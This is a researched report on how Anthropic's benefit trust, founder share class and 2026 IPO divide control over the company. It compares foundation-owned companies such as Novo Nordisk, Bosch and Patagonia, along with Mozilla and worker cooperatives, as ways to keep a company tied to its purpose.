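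The lawyers also tried to address the complaint that outside controllers know too little. Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets or to avoid work far greater than the information's usefulness would justify. In return, trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive before appointing a new trustee. This gives the company's leaders some influence over who supervises them, although the trustees make the final choice.

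Anthropic must also warn the trust before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, says these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. That is probably true only indirectly, because a warning gives the trust time to act through the directors it has elected but does not give it a veto.

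Anthropic expected the trust to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and concentrate on rare, extreme risks, for instance by making sure that managers had a reason to test new models carefully instead of rushing to be first. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, in its stock market filing, the company explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees think a model is too dangerous, they can advise against releasing it and replace directors who disagree, but they cannot halt the release themselves, as OpenAI's safety committee can.

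### Five kinds of share

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, and they began trading the next day. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Ruwitch (2026) in *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that this price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic also sold shares privately at the same time, and Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the net proceeds from both sales at about $117 billion.

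Some of the buyers were Anthropic's suppliers. Google paid about $10 billion, which cut the amount Anthropic could still request from it from $20 billion to $10 billion. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of stock. Neither purchase gave the buyer much say in how Anthropic is run, because Anthropic had separated voting power from investment more thoroughly than most companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock.

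| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F (one share) | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | None |
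| A | The public, the co-founders and other stockholders | One per share, up to 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The trust's majority and the founders' majority apply to different votes, so it would be a mistake to add them together. Class T determines who fills most of the board seats, and Class F determines nearly everything else that stockholders vote on. In its filing, Anthropic told prospective buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

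The founders' voting majority doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Together the seven own roughly a tenth of the company. They have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company but still 50.1 percent of the votes. Issuing more shares can't reduce their share of the votes either. But if most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A holders, which would leave the decision to the public.

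The listing also took a board seat away from investors. In 2023 Anthropic created a seat for a director elected by its newer investors, and said this would give them direct representation "into the future". Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital held it in October 2026. Ordinary stockholders had elected two other directors, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Since the listing, the founders' share has decided the election of all three. The opposite happened to the founders of Lantern, the X-ray company.

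Public investors accepted these terms, and other technology companies have offered similar ones. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class fell slightly behind. The extra votes may not have caused the better results, since founders of very promising companies can demand more votes. Even so, a company as sought-after as Anthropic can probably raise money without giving public investors control.

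Ordinary stockholders can still sell, and a falling price would hurt the many employees who own stock and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. It will probably have to raise more. In the third quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, partly because it spent $5 billion on short-term computing. It had made a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts its total computing commitments at $895.4 billion. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

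### Counting a contested vote

Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to TechCrunch's account of the filing, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) relayed in Chinese, the founders can elect three directors and the trust can elect three more without anyone's approval. The trust also proposes the seventh, but the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve that choice and let the employees vote on it. The committee can do the same if the trust wants to remove the seventh director without alleging misconduct.

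Suppose Anthropic has built a model that customers are eager to buy. The company's safety researchers want to test it for six more months, but the founders want to release it now. The three directors whom the founders elected vote for release.

| | For release | For delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four of the trust's directors want a delay | 3 | 4 | Delay |
| The seventh director sides with the founders | 4 | 3 | Release |
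| The seventh seat is empty | 3 | 3 | Tie |

If the trust's four directors all vote for delay, neither the founders nor the public stockholders can remove any of them. On this count, the trust can prevail in a direct dispute with the founders, which most outside guardians can't do.

If the seventh director votes for release, the trust can try to replace them. The nominating committee can then put the question to a staff vote. If the staff want the model released, the director stays and the majority for release holds. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They can do so only if the seventh director already sides with them, because the staff vote doesn't let them remove a director whom the trust wants to keep.

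An empty seat also hurts the trust. Jay Kreps, a director the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and the trust still hadn't replaced him in late October. Although it had the right to elect four of seven directors, it had elected only three of the six on the board, so it went five months without a majority. As loops points out, the charter in force in early October let the chief executive break a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei would therefore have decided a 3–3 split that month.

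All of this assumes that directors vote as the trust would like, but nothing obliges them to. The trust's three directors on the board in October were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. They know how to question a chief executive and read accounts, which is a fair point in the trust's favour. It is much harder to judge from their experience whether they would stop a profitable model because of a danger that might never appear.

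The trustees have changed in a similar way. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained by late October. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who has advised the government on security. The fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The four trustees are distinguished and probably hard to bully, but unlike Christiano, none of them has made a career of studying how advanced AI might go wrong. They would have to rely heavily on Anthropic's researchers to know when to object.

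### Why the staff have a vote

The employee vote looks like a response to Sam Altman's firing from OpenAI in November 2023, when staff got him reinstated by threatening to leave. TechCrunch observed that Anthropic seems to have written this kind of employee power into its rules.

A vote is more orderly than a mass resignation, and it shows the trust whether the staff support it before the company is in crisis. If the employees backed the trust's candidate against the nominating committee, the founders could hardly claim that the trust was a group of outsiders who didn't understand the company.

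But the people who would decide the dispute have a lot of money at stake. A long delay to an important model could cost an employee more than many years of salary, while the trustees would lose nothing. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter makes this point about superstakeholders, and the vote doesn't remove their leverage. Many people joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and some would vote for caution despite the loss. Whether they outnumber the others may change as the company hires.

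Employees also lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor, as Rijo found in the documents Anthropic filed with its prospectus. The stock has no cash value, so losing it is a small penalty. The rule mainly stops people at rival companies from voting on Anthropic's affairs, and does nothing to stop employees from threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did.

### Who can end the trust

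Anthropic said from the start that stockholders could overrule the trustees. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the arrangement. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust could elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe".

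Critics thought the stockholders' power to override the trustees might leave the trust with no real power. If stockholders can abolish the trust, it can only do what they will tolerate. Even without a vote, trustees who know they could lose one have a reason to avoid provoking it. The worry was hard to assess while Anthropic kept the trust agreement secret. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a writer who obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware reported that it contained voting thresholds for changing the trust, but that all his concerns remained in some form. When loops read a newer version of the charter in October 2026, it had no clause that let stockholders override the trustees. That power therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which the public couldn't read.

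Anthropic has since answered the complaint about secrecy. On 26 October it published the trust agreement, the founders' agreement, its charter and its bylaws as exhibits to its filing, as Rijo reported. The public had waited more than three years to see the rules of a body that Anthropic had presented as a protection for humanity, and Anthropic released them when it needed to sell stock.

Just before the listing, TechCrunch reported that ending the trust would take 85 percent of the ordinary stockholders. The trust could also end itself with the board's approval. Holders of slightly more than 15 percent of the votes could therefore stop the other stockholders from ending it, and the founders may already have nearly that much. They own about a tenth of all the shares, and a larger part of the voting shares, because most of Amazon's and Google's stock can't vote. Dario Amodei also votes the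 shares of two charities, under agreements that the charities can't cancel. As the founders give their stock away, they will be less able to protect the trust unless the recipients make similar agreements.

Small investors in listed companies often don't vote. If the 85 percent needed for an override refers to all shares, not just those voted, their not voting would have the same effect as voting to keep the trust. It is hard to imagine outside investors reaching that figure against the founders' wishes. When Anthropic was private, a few large investors could have agreed on a plan. The listing has spread the votes across far more people, which makes the override much less of a threat than it was when critics first wrote about it.

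The founders are a more immediate limit on the trust. They can stop it from replacing the seventh director with only the nominating committee and a majority of the staff, rather than 85 percent of any vote. They can also block most other changes that need a stockholder vote, such as a sale of the company. That power probably helps the mission for now. Anyone trying to buy Anthropic the way Elon Musk bought Twitter would have to persuade both a board that the trust mostly elects and at least four of the seven founders, however much they offered public stockholders.

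### The "Ben & Jerry's risk"

Some people think a guardian that investors can't remove is the greater danger. The law professor Jesse Fried made this argument about Ben & Jerry's in an interview with Fortune (2026). After the ice cream company's independent board decided to stop selling in the occupied West Bank, several American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in its owner, Unilever. "Basically these people could do whatever they wanted," Fried said of the directors, and Unilever couldn't easily remove them. He called the arrangement ill-considered and had assumed that nobody would copy it, but OpenAI later gave a nonprofit board similar power over a far more valuable company.

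Overseers who answer to no one can also harm the mission. OpenAI's board tried to protect the company's mission by removing Altman, but the attempt failed and drove out some of the mission's most likely defenders. Three of the directors who had tried to remove him lost their seats, and several well-known safety researchers later left the company. Trustees who appoint their own successors could also become careless, or attached to a theory about AI that turns out to be wrong, and nobody else could vote them out.

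On this view, the stockholders' override makes Anthropic's trust stronger. Investors who know they can stop a disaster can accept trustees who sometimes cost them money, and the company can then raise the billions it says it needs to influence how AI develops. A voting threshold as high as 85 percent would protect trustees from ordinary disagreements. If nearly every stockholder wanted the trustees gone, including employees and founders who had spent years on the mission, the trustees might well be wrong.

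The override's weak point is that 85 percent of stockholders would most likely unite over a financial loss. Suppose the trust's directors hold back a model for a year, the share price falls by a third, and stockholders lose $500 billion. The loss is the same whether the model was dangerous or the trustees were foolish, and stockholders may never find out which, because a prevented disaster leaves no evidence. The override therefore protects investors from trustees whose decisions lose them money, and a trust that does its job could sometimes lose them a great deal. It would be less useful against trustees who neglected the mission, since stockholders would have no financial reason to object.

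Still, the override requires a vote, and in Hart and Zingales's model people are much more willing to protect others when they vote than when they decide alone whether to sell. The decision would at least be public. But a guardian also needs protection from an owner who wants to get rid of it, which the Ben & Jerry's directors turned out not to have. Anthropic could address both dangers by letting a court or a public official remove trustees who abandon their purpose, and letting nobody remove them for costing money, but it hasn't done this.

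### What Anthropic has done when safety cost money

Anthropic's record is a better guide than its charter to how the company behaves under pressure, though the trust had no visible part in most of the decisions on record. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Cornell University professor Sarah Kreps as saying that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Anthropic has faced that test at least three times.

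In 2022 Anthropic had a working version of Claude months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. It decided to use the model for safety research and not to sell it, partly because it didn't want to speed up a race between AI companies. ChatGPT gained about 100 million users within two months, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Nobody knows how many of those users Claude would have won, but Anthropic probably gave up a very large lead by waiting. Because it once made this kind of sacrifice, a later charge of drift is meaningful. The company was small then, and its founders could make the decision without worrying about hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts.

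The second, less flattering case began in September 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion. It published a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous faster than it could protect against them. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on this history, compares the promise to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast. One longtime critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding in this way.

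Anthropic was able to loosen its own safety commitments. In May 2025, about a week before it released a model that required stricter security, it narrowed the security standard to exclude some threats from its own employees. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. Under the new policy, it would delay development only if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. By then investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, 95 times as much as when it made the promise.

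Kaplan may be right. If a careful company stops and careless ones don't, the world could end up with more dangerous AI, so someone who cared only about the founding purpose might have made the same change. But competitors were already racing in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing hurts the company. Anthropic kept the promise while it was easy to keep and rewrote it when that became hard. We would expect this from either drift or honest reconsideration. The policy was also easy to change, since the board could amend it after consulting the trust. By then the board included directors the trust had elected, and none of them publicly opposed the new version.

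That same week, Anthropic was refusing to give way to the US Defense Department over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The contract was worth up to $200 million, or about five days of Anthropic's revenue at the time. The department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, a much bigger threat because it put pressure on military contractors to stop using Claude. Anthropic's executives told a court that this could cost billions of dollars in 2026 alone. The company sued, and *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investment guide, reports that a federal court in California ruled in August that the label was unlawful retaliation.

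The refusal is the strongest recent evidence that Anthropic will accept a serious loss for a principle. It had some commercial benefits, since many people admired it and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, but the company couldn't have counted on them when it refused. Anthropic held out alone against the government on military use in the same week that it decided not to pause without its competitors. The difference may be that Anthropic could still compete after refusing one customer's terms, but might not have been able to after a pause.

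In all three cases the company's leaders made the decision, and the trust didn't take its final form until after the first one. The evidence is therefore mainly about the founders, and whether it was wise to give them 50.1 percent of the votes. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who gets to say no when the mission and the business conflict, and so far at Anthropic it has been the people who run the company.

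That arrangement will end, though nobody knows when. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the group for 90 days, and the founders can also choose to give it up ten years after the listing. The trust has no expiry date. Once the share is gone, public stockholders would elect three of the directors, and the trust would have to deal with those stockholders without the founders as a buffer. It might then have to stop a profitable model for the first time, with trustees who had never worked with the people who wrote the mission and investors who had never had to listen to them.

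## How do foundation-owned and trust-owned companies hold to a purpose?

Foundations have controlled some European companies for a century or more, so these companies are better evidence than Anthropic's three-year-old trust on whether a purpose can outlast the founders who wrote it. A common name for such arrangements is now steward-ownership, which means that people or bodies tied to the company's purpose hold the votes and can't sell them for private gain. The founders of the Purpose Foundation, a Swiss nonprofit that promotes the idea, coined the term in 2015. Triodos Bank's *Characteristics of steward-ownership* notes that steward-ownership is still a niche and that no EU country has a legal form designed for it, so founders must combine existing ones.

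### Who votes and who gets the money

The Novo Nordisk Foundation can outvote all the other stockholders of Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Through a holding company, it controls 28.1 percent of the shares and 77.3 percent of the votes, according to Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025*. Most of the holding company's shares in Novo Nordisk carry ten times as many votes as the shares the public can buy, and the foundation's charter forbids selling these high-vote shares. The foundation's purposes under the charter are to provide a stable basis for its companies and to support scientific and humanitarian work. Its board would need the consent of the Danish authorities to change these terms, and the other stockholders have no say in the decision.

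A foundation owns all of Carl Zeiss, the German optics company. The physicist Ernst Abbe, who had been Zeiss's business partner, set up the foundation in 1889. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2022) repeats the usual description of the arrangement: nobody can sell the company, and its profits go back into the business or to the common good. In 1948 the authorities in the Soviet zone of Germany undid at least part of this arrangement by nationalising the original factory in Jena, while the company carried on in the west.

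Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, gives the votes and the dividends to different bodies. The charitable Robert Bosch Stiftung has about 94 percent of the capital, but it transferred its votes to a trust, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand. Bosch describes the trust's task as safeguarding the company's long-term existence and financial independence. After giving away most of its stake, the Bosch family keeps 0.001 percent of the capital and about 7 percent of the votes (Robert Bosch Stiftung, 2020). That leaves the trust with about 93 percent, enough to control the company without the charity's consent.

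Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* quotes Hans Merkle, who ran Bosch in 1972, as saying that separating the charity from voting control lets it work for the common good without questioning how the company does business. This protects the company from interference by a charity that knows little about manufacturing, but it also leaves the body devoted to the public good with no vote on how Bosch earns its money.

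The outdoor clothing company Patagonia made a similar split in September 2022. The founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave the voting stock, 2 percent of the shares, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98 percent went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the dividends it receives on protecting nature. Chouinard (2022) said in *Earth Is Now Our Only Shareholder* that the trust would have to approve directors and any change to the charter. By late 2025 Holdfast had received $180 million, according to FashionUnited's *Patagonia publishes first impact report*. But the family chooses and oversees the trust's leaders and also guides Holdfast's giving, so Fortune (2022) objected that the Chouinards had given away the profits and kept control. The trust's purpose limits what they can do with that control, but outsiders would find it hard to enforce.

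Ecosia, a German search engine that uses its profits to plant trees, wanted the security of a foundation without the cost of running one. In 2018 it gave the Purpose Foundation a golden share, which lets the foundation veto a sale of the company or a change to its basic rules. Ecosia's staff run everything else. According to the Purpose Foundation's *Ecosia*, nobody has a claim on the profits.

| Company | Votes | Claim on dividends |
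|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Foundation's holding company 77.3%, other stockholders 22.7% | Foundation's holding company 28.1%, other stockholders 71.9% |
| Bosch | Trust about 93%, family about 7% | Charitable foundation about 94% |
| Patagonia | Purpose trust 100% | Holdfast Collective 98%, purpose trust 2% |
| Ecosia | People in the company, with a veto for the Purpose Foundation | Nobody |

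Ecosia's restrictions, which its founder, Christian Kroll, calls irreversible, can be reversed if the Purpose Foundation stops using its veto. According to the foundation, a council elected by the companies it oversees must approve the reappointment of its three board members and any change to its principles. The council protects Ecosia if the foundation starts making up new demands, but it would help less if many of the companies wanted looser rules at the same time.

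A golden share also can't prevent neglect. At Lantern, the X-ray company, a golden shareholder with these powers could stop the founders from selling to a buyer who would close the rural clinic service, but not from keeping the company and gradually neglecting the clinics. Thomas suggests writing measurable goals into the charter and giving investors votes if the company misses them. That would work with investors who care about the goals, but an ordinary venture fund would probably use its new votes to push for an exit.

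### What the Danish research found

Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies for statistical studies. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, followed 394 companies that belonged to foundations in 2003 and compared them with about 50,000 others over the next decade. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees and the others 38, so the researchers repeated most of their tests using only large companies, and again using only family-owned ones.

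By one estimate, a foundation-owned company has a 30 percent chance of lasting more than 40 years, compared with 10 percent for other companies. In Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*, Steen Thomsen went further, saying that industrial foundations, the Danish name for foundations that own businesses, last five times longer than other types of company. These comparisons overstate the advantage of foundation ownership because founders typically hand over companies that are already mature, perhaps 30 years old. Companies that failed early never had the chance to become foundation-owned.

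A fairer comparison starts at age 30. Over the following 30 years, about 30 percent of the foundation-owned companies disappeared, against 80 percent of the others. The gap is still very large, but founders choose which companies to endow and presumably choose sound ones. Thomsen and colleagues also counted many takeovers and mergers as disappearances. A foundation whose charter directs it to keep the company will sell less often, so some of the difference comes from the rules rather than from how well the companies were run. After adjusting for size and profits, the researchers found no significant difference between foundation-owned and family-owned companies in how often they closed or were taken over.

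The foundation-owned companies relied less on debt. Equity funded 52 percent of their assets, compared with 42 percent at other companies, and the share was still 6 percentage points higher than at comparable family firms. They also changed managers less often. The evidence on long-term investment is much weaker. On a 0-to-1 index of long-term behaviour, foundation ownership added about 0.01 to an average of 0.46. On the index's investment component, foundation-owned companies scored no higher than family firms. The researchers had poor data on research spending at unlisted companies, so they may have missed a real difference.

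The 2018 study didn't test profitability, but foundation-owned companies seem to do about as well as others. Thomsen's earlier Danish studies found this, as did a 2002 study of German companies by Markus Herrmann and Günter Franke. A 2020 comparison of German companies by Jörn Block and colleagues was less favourable. In theory, profitability should suffer because a foundation's directors don't get rich if the company does well. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) adds that such companies may grow slowly if they can't raise money on the stock market. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), which reviews research from several European countries and the United States, concludes that the model is financially sustainable but needs a climate of good governance that "cannot be taken for granted".

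How the foundation behaves also seems to matter. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies and found that they performed better when the foundation kept more distance from the company's management. This counts against OpenAI's practice of putting mostly the same people on the boards of its foundation and its company.

### A long life is not a public benefit

None of these measures shows whether patients, customers or anyone else was better off. A company can survive for a century, borrow little and keep its managers while doing a good deal of harm. Bosch supplied engine software that Volkswagen used to cheat in emissions tests, and in 2019 it paid a €90 million fine in Germany for failing to supervise its staff properly. In the United States, Novo Nordisk raised the list price of a vial of its NovoLog insulin over many years, to $289, then announced a 75 percent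 cut in 2023 under heavy political pressure. Middlemen received much of that money as rebates. Sanofi, a listed French company with no foundation in control, behaved in much the same way, so there is little sign that the foundation made Novo Nordisk treat American diabetics any better.

The clearest public benefit comes from the foundations' grants. The Novo Nordisk Foundation awarded about 10 billion kroner (nearly $1.5 billion) in 2024, much of it for medical research. But grants are an equally good reason to own any profitable company, even one that makes something useless. A founder who wants to change what a company does needs both a charitable owner and a charter that specifies what the owner should demand of the business.

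The research also offers little evidence about young companies that lose money. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership doesn't suit every company, because it requires a solid base of the owners' own money and enough incoming cash to pay for much of the company's growth. Most of the companies they studied had reached that point before their founders gave them away.

### Novo Nordisk's new board

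In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its voting control to overhaul the board of Novo Nordisk. The company had lost much of its lead in weight-loss drugs to Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half since the previous summer. Novo Nordisk replaced its chief executive and announced 9,000 job cuts. The foundation then pushed to replace directors much faster than the board wanted. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors said they would leave. In November the foundation elected its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to chair the company too. Sørensen, who had been the company's chief executive until 2016, said the old board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market.

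The foundation was trying to fix a business problem, which was within its purpose because its charter requires it to look after the company. Its holding company's results also influence how much it can give to charity each year, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*. BioSpace (2026) reported that the holding company's assets fell 34 percent in 2025, to €93 billion, mainly because of Novo Nordisk's share price. The episode also fits the Danish data, in which managers were more likely to leave after a loss-making year if the company was owned by a foundation rather than a family.

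OpenAI's nonprofit failed to remove Sam Altman after staff threatened to leave, but Novo Nordisk's foundation removed most of the company's board without facing such a threat. Novo Nordisk would have kept its factories and patents even if some staff had resigned, and the foundation was asking everyone to make more money. The foundation would also have had the votes to make Novo Nordisk sell its drugs at cost, but there is no known case of it trying, so we can't conclude that this would have been as easy.

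### Mozilla and its one big customer

The Mozilla Foundation, an American nonprofit, owns all of the company that makes the Firefox web browser, so the company has no outside stockholders to satisfy. Most of its revenue comes from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. In May 2025 Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified that Firefox brought in about 90 percent of the company's revenue and that about 85 percent of this came from Google, which works out to roughly three-quarters of the total.

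Muhlheim was testifying because a court had found that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, and the US government wanted to ban such payments. Mozilla, which had become known for weakening Microsoft's dominance of web browsers, opposed the ban because Firefox might not survive without Google's money. The judge, Amit Mehta, allowed the payments to continue that September, partly because a ban would harm companies like Mozilla.

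Mozilla has sometimes acted against Google's interests despite taking its money. In 2019 Firefox began blocking many of the cookies that advertisers use to follow people around the web. Mozilla had also made Yahoo the default search engine for its American users in 2014, when Yahoo offered better terms, and it went back to Google three years later. It had more freedom when there was a second serious bidder. Ecosia has a milder version of the same problem because it relies on Microsoft and Google for search results and advertising. Either company could decline to renew its contract, even though Ecosia's golden share can block them from buying it.

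### Could an AI company use these structures?

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an AI company could give a golden share to a perpetual purpose trust, which has no end date. A committee of ordinary people, chosen by lot to be representative of the public, would run the trust. The paper also mentions letting stakeholders elect the committee. The golden share could outvote all the other shares combined, making it far more powerful than Ecosia's. The Collective Intelligence Project's idea is closer to Ecosia's. An outside organisation could pull an "emergency brake" if the company violated its mission in specific ways.

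Members of a committee chosen by lot would own no stock and have no industry career to protect, unlike most directors. They would probably do well with rare questions that they could study for a few weeks, such as whether to let a company drop its founding purpose. Deciding whether a new model is safe to release would be much harder, because the committee would depend on the company for information, as other outside overseers do. It would need its own experts and a budget that the company couldn't cut. It would also need a definition of "the public", which is hard to settle for a product with users in nearly every country. Citizens' assemblies have advised governments and technology companies, but controlling a large company would be a new role for them.

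A veto over sales alone would not have stopped Microsoft's deal with Inflection. A better veto would also cover large licences and transfers of key technology, though no veto could stop the staff from leaving.

How much money Lantern could raise depends on which rights it withholds from investors. Suppose its founders gave a foundation all their shares, with ten votes each, and every other share had one vote. The foundation would keep a majority of the votes as long as it owned more than one-eleventh of the company, or about 9 percent. Lantern could sell investors almost 91 percent of its future profits without the foundation losing control. Novo Nordisk raises money on the stock market this way, and Anthropic's IPO suggests that investors will accept very little voting power in an AI company they badly want to own.

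A company that follows Ecosia and gives nobody a claim on its profits can only borrow, seek donations or spend what it earns. These sources provide far too little money to compete with the largest AI developers. Bosch, which pays for its growth mostly out of its own earnings, has sales of about €90 billion and spends roughly €8 billion a year on research and development, less than OpenAI lost in one quarter. Even a very rich foundation would have to build on a smaller scale. The Novo Nordisk Foundation paid most of the cost of Gefion, a Danish AI supercomputer that opened in 2024 with 1,528 Nvidia chips. The year before, Inflection, which never led the industry, had planned for 22,000.

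Small companies may struggle to raise money even if they sell a share of their profits. When Thomas wrote, only two American companies used the golden share model he describes, in which investors get no votes. The founder of one of them, the clothing maker Ziel, said it took "a lot of time and energy" to find investors, who disliked this arrangement and worried about their returns. The Collective Intelligence Project expects an established company like Anthropic to cope with this wariness much better than a new one. American tax law is another obstacle, because it penalises most private foundations that own more than 20 percent of a business. Patagonia avoided the problem by using a different kind of nonprofit.

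A company can lock in its purpose much more easily before it takes on investors. The Chouinards owned Patagonia outright, so they had nobody to persuade. Ecosia had one outside investor, an entrepreneur whom Kroll calls Tim, and he agreed to give up any right to get his money back. Few investors would do that, and a venture fund's partners hardly could. The German toy company Stapelstein converted later, and its founder says in Purpose Foundation's *Stapelstein Case Study* that disagreements about the company's future and its profits made the change so exhausting that he would set up the structure at the very beginning if he could start again. But a company can convert even after taking venture capital. *Steward Ownership made us coherent* (Kazanjian, 2025) describes how the Finnish software company Sharetribe moved from venture capital ownership to steward-ownership.

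After Lantern's third round, a golden share that blocked every sale would take away its investors' most likely exit, so they would refuse it unless someone bought them out. They might accept one that blocked only a change of purpose and let the company go public. Anthropic's early investors can already sell their shares on the market, so its founders could try to replace their special voting share with a golden share held by a trust. Public stockholders would have good reason to object, because they are due to gain the founders' votes eventually.

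## Could a cooperative build and run AI systems?

A cooperative keeps votes away from investors by giving them to the people who work for the business or use it, rather than to a few trustees, as foundations and trusts do. Cooperatives already run banks, supermarkets and power stations, but the rules that protect them from investors also make it hard to raise the money that the largest AI models need.

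### One member, one vote

The International Cooperative Alliance's *Cooperative identity* sets out the usual rules for cooperatives. Each member has one vote, however much money they put in, and earns limited interest on that money or none. The members decide together whether to save any surplus or share it out according to how much each member used the cooperative or worked for it.

Suppose 500 rural clinics set up a cooperative to do what Lantern, the X-ray company, does. A clinic that sends in 2 percent of the X-rays would get 2 percent of any surplus the cooperative paid out, but it would have only one of the 500 votes.

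This cooperative would belong to its users. If Lantern's programmers and radiologists owned it instead, it would be a worker cooperative. A few cooperatives have several kinds of members. Ampled, an American website where fans paid musicians a monthly sum, gave musicians, workers and fans three board seats each, according to E2C.how's *Ampled* (2023). The legal scholar Henry Hansmann expects such cooperatives to be rare, because groups with different interests find it hard to decide things together. At Lantern, for example, the radiologists would want higher fees than the clinics would.

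### Shares that never rise in price

A member who buys a share for $100 usually gets $100 back when they leave, even if the cooperative has become very valuable. Members can't get rich by selling their shares, so they have no reason to prepare the business for an exit.

Venture funds have no reason to invest, either. The fund that put $5 million into Lantern needed $420 million back. If a cooperative paid it 5 percent interest a year, the fund would have $7.5 million after ten years, and it could still lose everything if the business failed. Italian law is stricter than this example in some ways. Outside financiers can hold at most a third of the votes in a worker cooperative, and at least 30 percent of profits must go into reserves that members can never withdraw (Benveniste, 2026, *Buying Out the Means of Production*).

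Members may also be reluctant to invest. Burdín (2013), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, sets out the main theoretical reasons. First, workers in a collectively owned business lose their claim on its profits when they leave. Suppose new equipment costs $1,000 per worker and earns $200 per worker each year for ten years. A worker who stays all ten years doubles her money, but one who retires after three gets back only $600, so she would vote against it. Workers who do invest also risk losing their savings and their jobs at the same time. Lenders worry too, because members could vote themselves high wages and leave the loan unpaid.

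### Do cooperatives survive and perform well?

The simplest figures favour cooperatives. Fabre and Loose, in *Well-being at work*, put the five-year survival rate of French worker cooperatives at 76 percent, compared with 61 percent for all French companies. *Anarchist Automation* (2026) repeats a British figure with a wider gap, about 80 percent against 44 percent.

These comparisons don't account for differences in how the businesses started. *Entry resources and the survival of worker‐owned firms* (Mirabel, 2025) matched French worker-owned firms with ordinary ones that had similar capital, size and founders, and most of the survival advantage disappeared. It remained in industries that need little capital or specialised knowledge, whereas AI needs a lot of both. Burdín's results from Uruguay are more favourable. He followed new firms from 1997 to 2009 and found that worker-managed ones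 were 29 percent less likely to close at any given time, after excluding very small firms and adjusting for tax differences.

Cooperatives seem to survive at least as well as comparable firms. Olsen (2013), in *The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation*, concludes that they are rare since few people start them, partly because workers lack savings and credit.

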